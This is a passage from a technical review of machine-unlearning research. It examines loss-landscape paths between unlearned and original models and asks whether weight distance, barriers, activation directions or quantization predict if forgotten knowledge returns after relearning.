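The passage score has almost collapsed by the time the answer score drops noticeably, even though only one number is changing and it affects both tests equally. Real models are more complicated, because some tokens are far more certain than others and Rouge-L can give credit after a mistake. But the order in which the scores fall can't by itself show that the model goes through two stages.

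Forget quality on TOFU has an even sharper threshold. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions from the unlearned model and the retrained reference. With 400 values from each model, a gap of 0.20 gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, 0.15 gives 0.0002, 0.10 gives 0.04 and 0.05 gives 0.70. Cheng and Amiri count any p-value above 0.05 as good unlearning. A model that approaches the reference steadily will therefore seem to make no progress for most of the line and then succeed suddenly. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found a flat floor with right-or-wrong scoring but not with likelihood scoring.

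The developer could distinguish between the two explanations by measuring the loss on forget-set passages and on the correct answers. These losses have no threshold, so a real difference in timing should still appear in their curves. The developer could also test three-token pieces of the original text alongside three-token answers. As a control, the developer could follow a line of the same length in a random direction, extending it if necessary until the scores drop. If verbatim copying fails first there too, the order isn't specific to unlearning.

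We could call the later forgetting deeper only if we also knew what information remains in the weights. Relearning experiments that start from several values of t could test this, but Cheng and Amiri don't report any. Their pattern is still useful in practice because it shows that an unlearned model that no longer copies its training text may still answer questions about it. On the path from the unlearned model back towards the original, the model can answer those questions again before it can copy the text.

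### Paths between two unlearned models

Most of Cheng and Amiri's experiments connect two unlearned models made from the same original. For a path to count as barrier-free, the retain-set loss at every point must be no higher than the linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends, and the forget-set loss must be no lower than its own interpolation. A barrier on the forget set is therefore a drop in loss, which would mean that models along the path recover material that both unlearned models had lost.

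They tried straight lines and quadratic curves with one trained control point, but their tables of barrier heights don't separate the two. The heights are calculated relative to the worse endpoint and averaged over all forget-set measures, so they have no single unit and are useful only for comparison. The mean barrier is the average excess along the whole path.

| How the two unlearned models were trained | Mean barrier | Maximum barrier |
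|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, different seeds | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Both with a curriculum | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both with second-order optimization | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One with a curriculum, one without | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One with second-order optimization, one without | 1.8 | 8.1 |

A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the training examples, such as from easy to hard. Second-order optimization uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step.

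Models that differed only in their random seed usually had smooth paths between them. On TOFU, the paths for gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO were almost perfectly smooth. On MUSE, models all along the NPO and SimNPO paths showed strong forgetting and good retain-set performance. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU also had smooth paths on MUSE, but some of these joined models that had unlearned poorly, so a smooth path doesn't mean that the models at its ends are good. Chance differences between runs still seem to matter less here than they did for BERT's MNLI classifiers.

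Results for image and text classifiers were less regular. With random labeling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, forgetting was weaker in the middle of the path, more so on the straight line than on the curve. With bad teaching, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set, the straight line was smooth but the search failed to find a good curve. One must exist, because a quadratic curve whose control point lies halfway between the ends is the straight line, so finding a bad curve is not evidence that there is no good one.

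Mixing two kinds of training had a larger effect than changing the seed. When only one model was trained with a curriculum, the maximum barrier rose from 3.0 to 8.8. Cheng and Amiri conclude that the two models probably lie in separate basins, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The mean barrier rose much less, from 1.2 to 2.0, so the rise in the maximum may come from narrow peaks or from a few of the paths. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and Amiri (2025) described such a case on TOFU, where the path for gradient difference was smooth with forget sets of 1% and 10% of the data but had a sudden drop in forget quality at 5%. They concluded then that training with and without a curriculum probably reached roughly the same low-loss region.

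### Smooth paths between poor models

Barriers also shrank as the model or the forget set grew. The table gives the maximum barrier for models with one, three and eight billion weights.

| Forget set | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri report that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning. The choice of baseline may explain part of this connection. If the original model scores 0.90 on forget-set questions and both unlearned models still score 0.85, a model between them has little room to score higher. If both unlearned models score 0.10, the score between them could rise to nearly 0.90. A low barrier may therefore mean only that neither model forgot much.

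Cheng and Amiri also propose smoothness as a sign of how difficult a forget set is to unlearn. They compared an easy, a default and a hard forget set and found maximum barriers of 10.3, 18.1 and 18.5, so only the easy set stands out clearly. Forget-set size showed the opposite pattern, with larger sets having lower barriers but worse unlearning. Anyone who uses smoothness to measure difficulty therefore needs to check first that the models at both ends have forgotten the material.

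### Privacy scores along a flat path

Two models from the same low-loss region can differ greatly on a measure left out of the plot. For two RMU models on the news articles in MUSE, Cheng and Amiri found a path on which verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization and retain-set knowledge hardly changed, but the privacy score PrivLeak moved between −100 and +100.

PrivLeak is the MUSE score for whether an outsider can detect the forget set. To calculate it, Lee and colleagues score each text by how improbable its least likely tokens are under the model. They then calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a random forget-set text is more improbable than a random text the model never saw. As a percentage,

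PrivLeak = 100·(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained reference) / AUC of retrained reference.

The reference usually has an AUC of about 0.5, since neither group of texts was in its training data. A score of −100 then means that every forget-set text is still more probable than every unseen text, so the model has unlearned too little. A score of +100 means that every forget-set text has become less probable than every unseen text. That drop also reveals which texts the developer tried to remove.

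Extreme scores are also common at the ends of paths. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a gradient-free unlearning method, reports scores above 100 for NPO and gradient difference on the same news articles. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the underlying attack's results can vary strongly with the choice of test texts. But if Cheng and Amiri scored every model on the same texts, that choice can't explain the whole swing along a single path.

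If PrivLeak runs from −100 to +100 along a path, some model on the path must score close to zero, which is the retrained reference's score. A developer could pick that model and pass the privacy test, even though it answers questions about the forget set much as its neighbors on the path do. A good PrivLeak score alone is therefore weak evidence of removal.

Cheng and Amiri give a second example of models in one basin that behave differently. On a dataset of drug interactions, two models unlearned by bad teaching were connected by a path along which forget-set accuracy was stable but retain-set and test-set accuracy varied substantially. By the paper's definition, a large drop in retain-set accuracy would count as a barrier, so this example doesn't fit the claim as well as the RMU one.

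### Lines to the retrained reference

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between unlearned models and a retrained reference. On TOFU, most methods kept fairly stable general performance along the line, but their forgetting scores did not change smoothly. Only NPO had a smooth line to the reference. They take this as a sign that most methods unlearn by a different mechanism from retraining, relying on an earlier claim that models joined by a low-loss line share mechanisms.

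Two retrained references may not connect to each other, so the comparison needs a control line between two references trained with different seeds. A method's failure to connect to a reference counts against the method only if the control line is smooth. Even a smooth line between the unlearned model and a reference would not show what information the unlearned model retains.

Lines between different unlearning methods are also hard to interpret. Gradient ascent had smooth forget-set curves to every other method, although gradient difference differed clearly from both NPO and SimNPO. Cheng and Amiri suggest that all the methods handle forget-set examples similarly. A simpler possibility is that gradient ascent damaged its model so badly that mixing in more of its weights just lowered every score. The large retain-set differences they found for these pairs fit that explanation.

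### Averaging models along a path

In the earlier version, Cheng and Amiri noticed that some models in the middle of a path had better unlearning scores than the models at either end. The later version turns this into a method. It averages the weights of five models, which are the two unlearned models at the ends of a path and three equally spaced models between them. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than any of the five.

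On a straight line, this average is the midpoint, so sampling more models doesn't change it. On a quadratic curve, it lies halfway between the midpoint of the curve and the midpoint of the straight line. Therefore, only the trained control point can make the method differ from ordinary averaging of two models.

For NPO on WMDP, averaging lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 24.1% to 21.5%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and NPO was already near that level before averaging. Cheng and Amiri count the drop as better unlearning, but, as with CLIP's 2.7% on MNIST after negation, a score below chance doesn't show that the model has lost more knowledge.

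In a relearning experiment, Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned the unlearned models on ordinary Wikipedia text and tested them again on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The models trained with standard NPO quickly relearned the forgotten knowledge, while the averaged models relearned much less of it. Cheng and Amiri attribute the difference to a flatter loss around the averaged weights.

Averaging also uses more computation, because it requires two unlearning runs and, for a curve, training a control point. A single NPO run with the same total computation would be a fairer comparison. It would also help to know the weight distances from the original model, since averaging may have changed how far relearning had to move the weights. The result justifies further tests of averaging as a defense, but resistance to one kind of fine-tuning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

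### Searching a curved path for a better model

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use a curve to carry out the unlearning itself, in a method they first released in 2025. One end is the original model θₒ. The other is a model θₚ that an existing method has already unlearned, perhaps badly. Between them lies the curve

θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θₒ + 2t(1 − t)·θ_c + t²·θₚ,

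where θ_c is a third set of weights, the control model.

The search works as follows:

1. Draw a random t and build the model at that point on the curve.
2. Calculate its retain-set loss minus β times its forget-set loss, where β sets the strength of forgetting.
3. Adjust only the control model to lower this quantity, and repeat with new values of t.
4. Choose the point on the finished curve whose accuracies come closest to preset targets.

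The target for forget-set accuracy is the original model's accuracy on unseen images if the forget images are chosen at random, and zero if they make up a whole class. In the adaptive version, β drops to zero as soon as forget-set accuracy reaches the target, which prevents further forgetting. To save time, the search leaves some blocks of weights fixed, including those that matter most to the retain set.

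Shi and Wang tested the method on image classifiers. The table shows the results for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, using gradient difference to produce the model at the far end of the curve. The attack column shows the share of forget-set images that a membership inference attack classifies as not in the training data.

| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack | Minutes |
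|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 89.5% | 100% | 89.6% | 18.4% | 105.7 |
| Task-vector negation | 97.6% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 4.1% | 0.7 |
| Gradient difference | 93.0% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 11.7% | 3.0 |
| Curve search | 89.7% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 16.5% | 6.8 |

The curve search brought forget-set accuracy almost exactly to the reference's level with a fifteenth of the computation that retraining needs. Across seven starting methods, it roughly halved the average difference from the reference. The match was worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Retain-set accuracy there was 92.9%, compared with 99.5% for the reference.

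The best models always lay between t = 0.75 and t = 1. At t = 0.75, the original model contributes only 6% of the mixture, the control model 38% and the unlearned model 56%. The method is therefore closer to a further correction of the unlearned model than to a compromise with the original. Its training objective also has the same form as gradient difference. The curve still did better when Shi and Wang chose the best checkpoint from each ordinary unlearning run.

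Shi and Wang also argue that one model can't forget every example equally well, because examples have different best stopping times. They calculate that if 100 forget examples each have a best epoch out of ten, chosen independently and at random, about 3 × 10⁹⁹ separate models would be needed for a 95% chance that one suits every example. They acknowledge that independence is unrealistic and offer the number only as an illustration. The calculation doesn't show that a curve solves the problem, because each point on their curve is also a single model for all the examples.

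Shi and Wang also tried the straight line, using models unlearned by retain-set fine-tuning, random labeling and gradient ascent. No interpolated model was better than the unlearned one. They attribute this to loss barriers, but the unlearned models had also forgotten too little, with error rates on the forget set of 0.4%, 4.1% and 0.1%, compared with 10.5% for the reference. An unlearned model that has forgotten too little will usually be the best point on the line even if there is no barrier. A model that had forgotten too much would be a better test, because interpolating back towards the original could correct it. Shi and Wang tested such a model only with the curve, where the search brought it closer to the reference.

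## Testing whether distance and barriers predict relearning

Interpolation moves an unlearned model towards the original along a line fixed in advance. Relearning does not use the original weights, and the training determines the path. If an unlearned model's position in weight space predicted how easily it relearns, a developer could estimate the risk of relearning without running a test.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, proposed two predictors of relearning: the weight distance from the original model and the loss barrier on the straight line between the two models. They tested both on image classifiers small enough that they could also retrain a reference model.

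### A forget set of unusual images

They trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. After unlearning, they briefly fine-tuned the model on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forget-set images mixed in. They then measured accuracy on forget-set images held out of this fine-tuning. The retrained reference went through the same steps, and a method passed if its model was no more accurate on those images than the reference.

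The test is informative only if the forget-set images are atypical, because a model can label typical ones correctly without training on them. With 500 typical images, the reference model was nearly perfect before any relearning, so there was almost nothing to recover and all the methods looked alike. Random images gave almost the same result, because most images of airplanes are typical. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose the images with the lowest consistency scores, which other researchers had computed to measure how reliably models label an image left out of their training. The reference model labeled just under half of these correctly. If an unlearned model reaches a much higher accuracy after training on the retain set alone, the difference must come from something it kept.

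Several methods failed badly when the unlearned model was fine-tuned on the retain set alone. SCRUB trains a model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Circuit Breakers pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set images away from the original's. Random relabeling gives each forget-set image a new random label at every step. All three brought forget-set accuracy down to around 50%, close to the reference's. Fine-tuning then raised it to nearly 100%, while the reference's accuracy hardly changed.

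The ranking of the methods was the same when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. Siddiqui and colleagues also fine-tuned a SCRUB model on test images it had never seen, and it recovered less than when fine-tuned on the retain set. This may be because the original network learned the retain and forget images together, so fitting the retain images again moves the weights towards a solution that fits both.

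A simple privacy attack that uses the loss to guess whether an image was in the training data did not detect the problem. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference, compared with 50% for random guessing. TAR, a method designed to make unlearned language models withstand fine-tuning, added no resistance in these image models.

### Distance and barriers in image classifiers

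SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabeling left the weights close to the original. Two other methods moved the weights further, and the resulting models relearned less. One fine-tunes on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The other, L1-sparse training, fine-tunes with a penalty that drives many weights towards zero. Fine-tuning on the retain set without weight decay or the L1 penalty produced no unlearning.

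The barriers followed a similar pattern. Accuracy stayed high on the line from the original to the SCRUB model but dropped on the lines to the models trained with weight decay or the L1 penalty. It also dropped on the line to the retrained reference, although the reference and the original started from the same random weights.

The evidence is about a dozen methods with one run each and no error bars, and Siddiqui and colleagues judged the relationship from plots. When measuring barriers, they mixed the two models' batch-normalization statistics at each point on the line instead of recomputing them, which can by itself lower accuracy in the middle. This error probably grows with the distance between the models, so the barrier may partly reflect distance.

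### Three methods that push the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues then built unlearning methods that create distance or a barrier on purpose:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. Across 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about 66.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set with an extra term in the loss that favors a larger distance from the original weights.
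- Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) lowers the retain-set loss of the model itself while raising the loss, on both sets, at the midpoint of the line to the original.

The first two resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights only a short distance, and it resisted relearning less. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it acts on the model's outputs and changes the weights only indirectly. They conclude that distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than barriers do.

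The barrier near a minimum is roughly dᵀHd/8, so a short move in a direction of sharp curvature can produce a high barrier. Relearning may also avoid the barrier on the straight line by following a low-loss curve around it, like those that join separately trained networks.

Greater resistance to relearning came with lower test accuracy. The next table compares fine-tuning with weight decay and Weight Distortion after different amounts of unlearning. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and "relearning" here means fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

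| Method and epochs of unlearning | Test accuracy before relearning | Forget-set accuracy before relearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 | 93.8% | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay, 10 | 92.5% | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Weight decay, 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
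| Weight Distortion, 10 | 86.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

The number of epochs matters because unlearning for 100 epochs took about 2.5 hours, compared with 3 hours for training the original network, so a developer might as well retrain. Weight Distortion gave most of its resistance after one epoch, while weight decay needed the full 100.

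Even after 100 epochs, the Weight Distortion model regained about 13 percentage points on the forget set, while the reference gained almost nothing. Part of the gain may be general improvement rather than recovered memory, because test accuracy also rose by nearly four points.

The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset and model. On CIFAR-100, CBFT resisted relearning well. The larger ResNet-34 models unlearned with Weight Dist Reg relearned easily when Siddiqui and colleagues reused their ResNet-18 settings. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, SCRUB's forget-set accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4% during relearning, while the reference model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had forgotten little before relearning, so this is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result.

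*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) extends the idea of adding noise by repeatedly mixing the current weights with freshly drawn random ones, which combines weight decay with noise. Enough rounds of mixing would turn the trained network into an untrained one, and training it on the retain set would then amount to retraining from scratch. Adding noise and repairing the damage can therefore be seen as partial retraining, which helps explain both the resistance to relearning and the lost accuracy.

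### Why a longer move can be almost as easy to undo

A simple calculation shows when distance should matter. Suppose the original model sits at a minimum of the retain-set loss and unlearning has moved it a short way. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the displacement. Each step of training on the retain set then multiplies the displacement in a direction with curvature h by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate. After T steps, the fraction left is

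(1 − ηh)^T ≈ e^(−ηhT).

After 300 steps, 5% of the displacement is left if ηh = 0.01, and 97% is left if ηh = 0.0001. Retain-set training therefore undoes the changes that hurt retain-set performance and leaves most of the others in place.

Under this approximation, doubling the distance adds little resistance to relearning, and direction matters much more. If ηh = 0.01, training needs only about 69 extra steps to halve the displacement and cancel the doubling. But a model that has left the original basin may have no downhill route back. Distance could then predict resistance because longer moves are more likely to leave the basin. This would fit the image classifiers, where the resistant models tended to have both larger distances and larger barriers. It also suggests that distance should predict resistance less well for language models that stay in the original basin.

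### Direct tests on language models

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some evidence that language models resist relearning better when unlearning moves their weights further. Its method, REPO, trains a model to stop producing toxic text by acting directly on its internal representations. REPO changed the weights more than NPO and DPO, another preference-based method, especially from the middle layers to the last, and it resisted relearning better. But REPO also differs from the other two in what it trains, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance.

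*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested the predictor directly. The researchers made Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion weights unlearn invented authors from TOFU, then fine-tuned them on the retain set, the forget set or both. They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete after seeing the beginning. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest correctly, its extraction strength is 0.25.

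The table gives averages over three forget-set sizes for the larger model, with relearning on both sets. Selective pruning removes neurons that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. Forget-retain pruning (FRP), the paper's own method, sets individual weights to zero using a similar criterion.

| Model | Weight distance | Extraction strength before relearning | Extraction strength after relearning | General ability before relearning |
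|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 5.0 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient difference | 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.553 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.589 |
| FRP | 182.2 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but RMU's extraction strength rose by 0.70 and NPO's by only 0.20. Selective pruning moved them more than a hundred times further than NPO and still recovered more. The retrained reference recovered least of all, yet it lies only 5.0 from the original, because the two share the same pretraining and differ only in the fine-tuning on invented authors. True removal on TOFU therefore doesn't require moving the weights far.

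Across thirty models, covering five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36. A value of −1 would mean that models further away always recovered less. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.36 about one time in twenty. Without the FRP models, the correlation shrank to −0.10, and for the three-billion-weight models it became slightly positive.

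Barriers predicted relearning even less well than distance did. On the smaller Llama model, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found no barrier, meaning no rise in loss, between the original model and any of 42 models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or FRP. These methods include the ones whose models relearned most and the one whose models relearned least. Only selective pruning produced barriers, and it did so in all four models tested.

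A control with random noise shows that distance can be a misleading predictor of relearning. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the weights in one type of layer throughout Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the weights a distance of 404. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and later training on retained data did not raise it. Because the distance was large, a predictor based on it would have classified the model as robust, although the model had hardly forgotten anything. This doesn't contradict the success of Weight Distortion in image models, because that method used noise five times as large per weight, in a much smaller network, and then repaired the network using only retain-set images.

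### Changes that relearning can't reach

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues propose looking at which weights changed. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for each weight contains its input as a factor. If an input is active on the forget set but nearly inactive on the retain set, training on the retain set can hardly change the weights attached to it, so an edit to those weights should survive. This protection weakens when the new training data includes forgotten examples, because they activate the input again.

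The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) measures how well an update targets weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Each weight W has a forget importance of |W|·f/r and a retain importance of |W|·r/f, where f and r are the average strengths of its input on the forget and retain sets. FRAG is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, minus the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the retain importances.

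Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1, the first with f = 2 and r = 0.5 and the second with f = 0.5 and r = 2. The forget importances are then (4, 0.25) and the retain importances (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a cosine of 0.998 with the forget importances and 0.062 with the retain importances, so FRAG is about 0.94. Changing both weights equally makes both cosines 0.75, so FRAG is zero. For the same reason, the noisy Qwen model got a low score despite its large distance.

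The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.78 between FRAG and recovery, or −0.74 without the FRP models. FRAG's advantage over distance is uncertain, because its reported correlations don't match the scores the paper lists for individual models. Without FRP, the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71 for the two model sizes, but the listed scores give only about −0.3 at each size, and at most about −0.4 if rounding hid small differences. The same scores do reproduce the paper's correlations for distance. Among the methods that change nearly all the weights, RMU had the highest average FRAG and the most recovery, although a higher FRAG should predict less recovery. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates pruning from these methods much better than it ranks them.

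The comparison at matched distances is stronger evidence that placement matters. In the smaller Llama model, selective pruning at a distance of 120 regained 0.144 of extraction strength, while FRP at 123 regained 0.049. FRP also left the model with less general ability (0.37 against 0.50), so part of its advantage may come from damage to the model.

Resistance also depends on how much relearning a test allows. For the largest forget set, RMU's extraction strength in the three-billion-weight model was 0.058 after training on the retain set and 0.075 after training on the forget set, but 0.810 after training on both. In the smaller model, ten passes through both sets raised extraction strength to 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, so FRP slowed recovery but did not prevent it. The reference reached 0.365, because ten passes teach the material even to a model that had not learned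 it before.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied directions in a model's activations instead of its weights in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to Llama-3.1-8B. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on forget-set text. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor components, where activations vary little.

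Their simplified theory predicts that after T steps of relearning, the share recovered along a component with variance σ² is about

1 − e^(−c·σ²·T),

where c is a constant. If relearning has recovered 95% of the change along one component, it has recovered only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The formula has the same form as the calculation for retain-set training, with activation variance in place of curvature.

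Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested this together with an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradients. The relearning test fine-tuned each model on 80% of the forgotten facts and measured how well it recovered the other 20%. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6% and guessing gives about 25%.

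| Unlearning method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

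MLP Breaking trains the outputs of certain layers to be perpendicular to the original ones. Targeting minor components made little difference to either method by itself, but the gains were larger in combination with CIR. The best combination almost preserved general knowledge, scoring 64.7% on the MMLU test compared with 65.1% for the original model. This supports the idea that direction matters, but focusing the loss on minor components doesn't make unlearning robust on its own.

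### Flat regions and smooth paths

Other work looks at the loss around the unlearned model. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its weights. In unlearning, it is meant to make forgetting survive small changes, including the first steps of relearning. Cheng and Amiri cite 2025 work by Chongyu Fan and colleagues that found more robust unlearning with this kind of training. In their own experiments, Cheng and Amiri found that averaging models along a smooth path slowed relearning, which they attribute to a flatter loss around the average.

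This finding and that of Siddiqui and colleagues, who associate resistance with barriers, can both hold because they concern different pairs of models. Cheng and Amiri looked for smooth paths between two unlearned models, while Siddiqui and colleagues looked for barriers between an unlearned model and the original. In the toy model with two weights, let (1, 1) be the original and let (−1, −1) and (−1.25, −0.8) be two unlearned models. The loss is almost constant along the line between the unlearned models, but there is a high barrier on the line from each of them to the original.

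A smooth path between two unlearned models does not protect them from relearning, because both could still share a basin with the original. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compared models unlearned on the whole forget set with models unlearned on a small part of it. Forgetting stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the two kinds. Both kinds still relearned when the researchers fine-tuned them on mathematics problems or news articles.

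The loss can also be flat in some directions but not in others. According to Xiao and colleagues, sharpness-aware training still changes activations mostly along the dominant components, where relearning easily reverses the changes. A flat region might slow the first steps of relearning, but the changes could still be easy to undo.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

Forgotten knowledge can also return without any training. To save memory, developers often quantize a language model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits by rounding each one to a coarse grid of allowed values. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both values round to 0.4, so quantization erases the change. If unlearning had moved the weight to 0.47, it would round to 0.5 and the change would survive.

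If weights are spread evenly between grid points 0.1 apart, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five across a rounding boundary. Rounding turns the change in those weights into a full step of 0.1. It erases the change in the other four-fifths, which round to the same values as in the original model.

Siddiqui and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that quantization can restore knowledge in unlearned language models. Zhang's group suspected that the weight changes from unlearning were too small to survive rounding, and proposed a higher learning rate to make them larger. Qian and colleagues found lower recovery for task vectors than for gradient ascent and NPO, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

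The changes in language models can be extremely small. RMU's distance of 1.5 in the three-billion-weight Llama model, spread evenly over all the weights, is a change of about 0.00003 per weight. Distance should matter more directly for rounding than for relearning, but how the change is distributed across the weights also matters. Moving one weight by 0.1 gives the same distance as moving 10,000 weights by 0.001 each, but rounding to a grid with steps of 0.1 keeps the single large change and removes about 99% of the small ones.

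Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their image classifiers. As they reduced the precision, forget-set accuracy stayed at the unlearned level until the network collapsed at around eight bits. Below that, it labeled every picture an airplane, which gave a meaningless 100% on a forget set of airplanes. They attribute the difference to size, since language models have far more weights and unlearning changes each one very little. But the image networks broke down before reaching the four-bit precision at which language models recover forgotten material, so the experiment couldn't test for recovery at that precision.

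## What a short path does and does not prove

Many unlearned language models lie close to the original, with no barrier between the two, and regain the forgotten material after a little training. Together these findings suggest an argument that would make recovery tests unnecessary:

1. Unlearning changes the weights only a little.
2. The unlearned model therefore stays in the original model's loss basin.
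3. A model in that basin still holds the knowledge that the original had.
4. Knowledge that remains in the weights is easy to recover.

If all four steps hold, a developer who finds a short, barrier-free line back to the original model can conclude that the method only suppressed the knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues come close to this view when they use distance and barriers to predict relearning, but they tested the prediction instead of assuming it.

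For step 1, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared weights before and after unlearning in two parts of a language model: the normalization layers, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the network's final activity into a score for every token. The cosine similarities were above 0.999. The paper calls these changes minimal but leaves open whether they affect the model's behavior. A weight vector that keeps its length can also move by about 4.5% of that length and still have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original.

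Step 2 held for the smaller Llama model that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and RMU, but steps 3 and 4 are harder to defend.

### Why a small update might leave knowledge behind

The argument is most persuasive for knowledge from pretraining. The same fact may appear in thousands of training documents and be stored across many weights that also serve other facts. An unlearning run is far shorter than pretraining, and it can stop as soon as the model's answers change. The easiest way to change them may be to block the answer late in the network and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

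*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that pretrained knowledge may be deeply entangled with other useful knowledge, while facts added by fine-tuning are relatively isolated. In its experiments, the fine-tuned facts collapsed much faster during unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that unlearning worked poorly when it changed only the last two layers, even though gradients there were large. It concluded that effective unlearning may need changes to deeper or more distributed weights.

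Recovery tests also support the argument. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) attacked models unlearned with gradient ascent, RMU or training on incorrect facts. For facts from pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, when unlearning had left their other abilities largely intact.

Evidence from activations is weaker. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) fed the same text to a model before and after unlearning and compared the activations layer by layer. They were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged. The paper concludes that the encoding of the sensitive knowledge is largely intact. But a model that never had this knowledge might process the text in much the same way in its early layers. Without a retrained reference model, we can't tell whether the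 similarity comes from retained knowledge or from ordinary text processing.

The best evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), in which Lee, Foote and colleagues made an unlearned model whose outputs were almost perfect. They trained an original model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a retrained reference on the English text alone, because Korean was the ability they wanted to remove. They then trained two students to copy the reference's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights.

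Both students came to match the reference closely. The researchers then fine-tuned the students and the reference on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest relearning. The student that started from the original weights learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed.

The reference was trained on only half as much text as the original, which might have made it learn more slowly in general. A second experiment, in which models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, makes this explanation less likely. The original and the reference trained for the same number of steps, and the result was the same.

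The two students' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, so the difference had to come from their weights. A model that starts with some knowledge can keep it even after learning to behave like a model without it. However, Lee, Foote and colleagues varied the starting weights and not how far the weights moved, so the experiment doesn't show that every model near the original has kept its knowledge.

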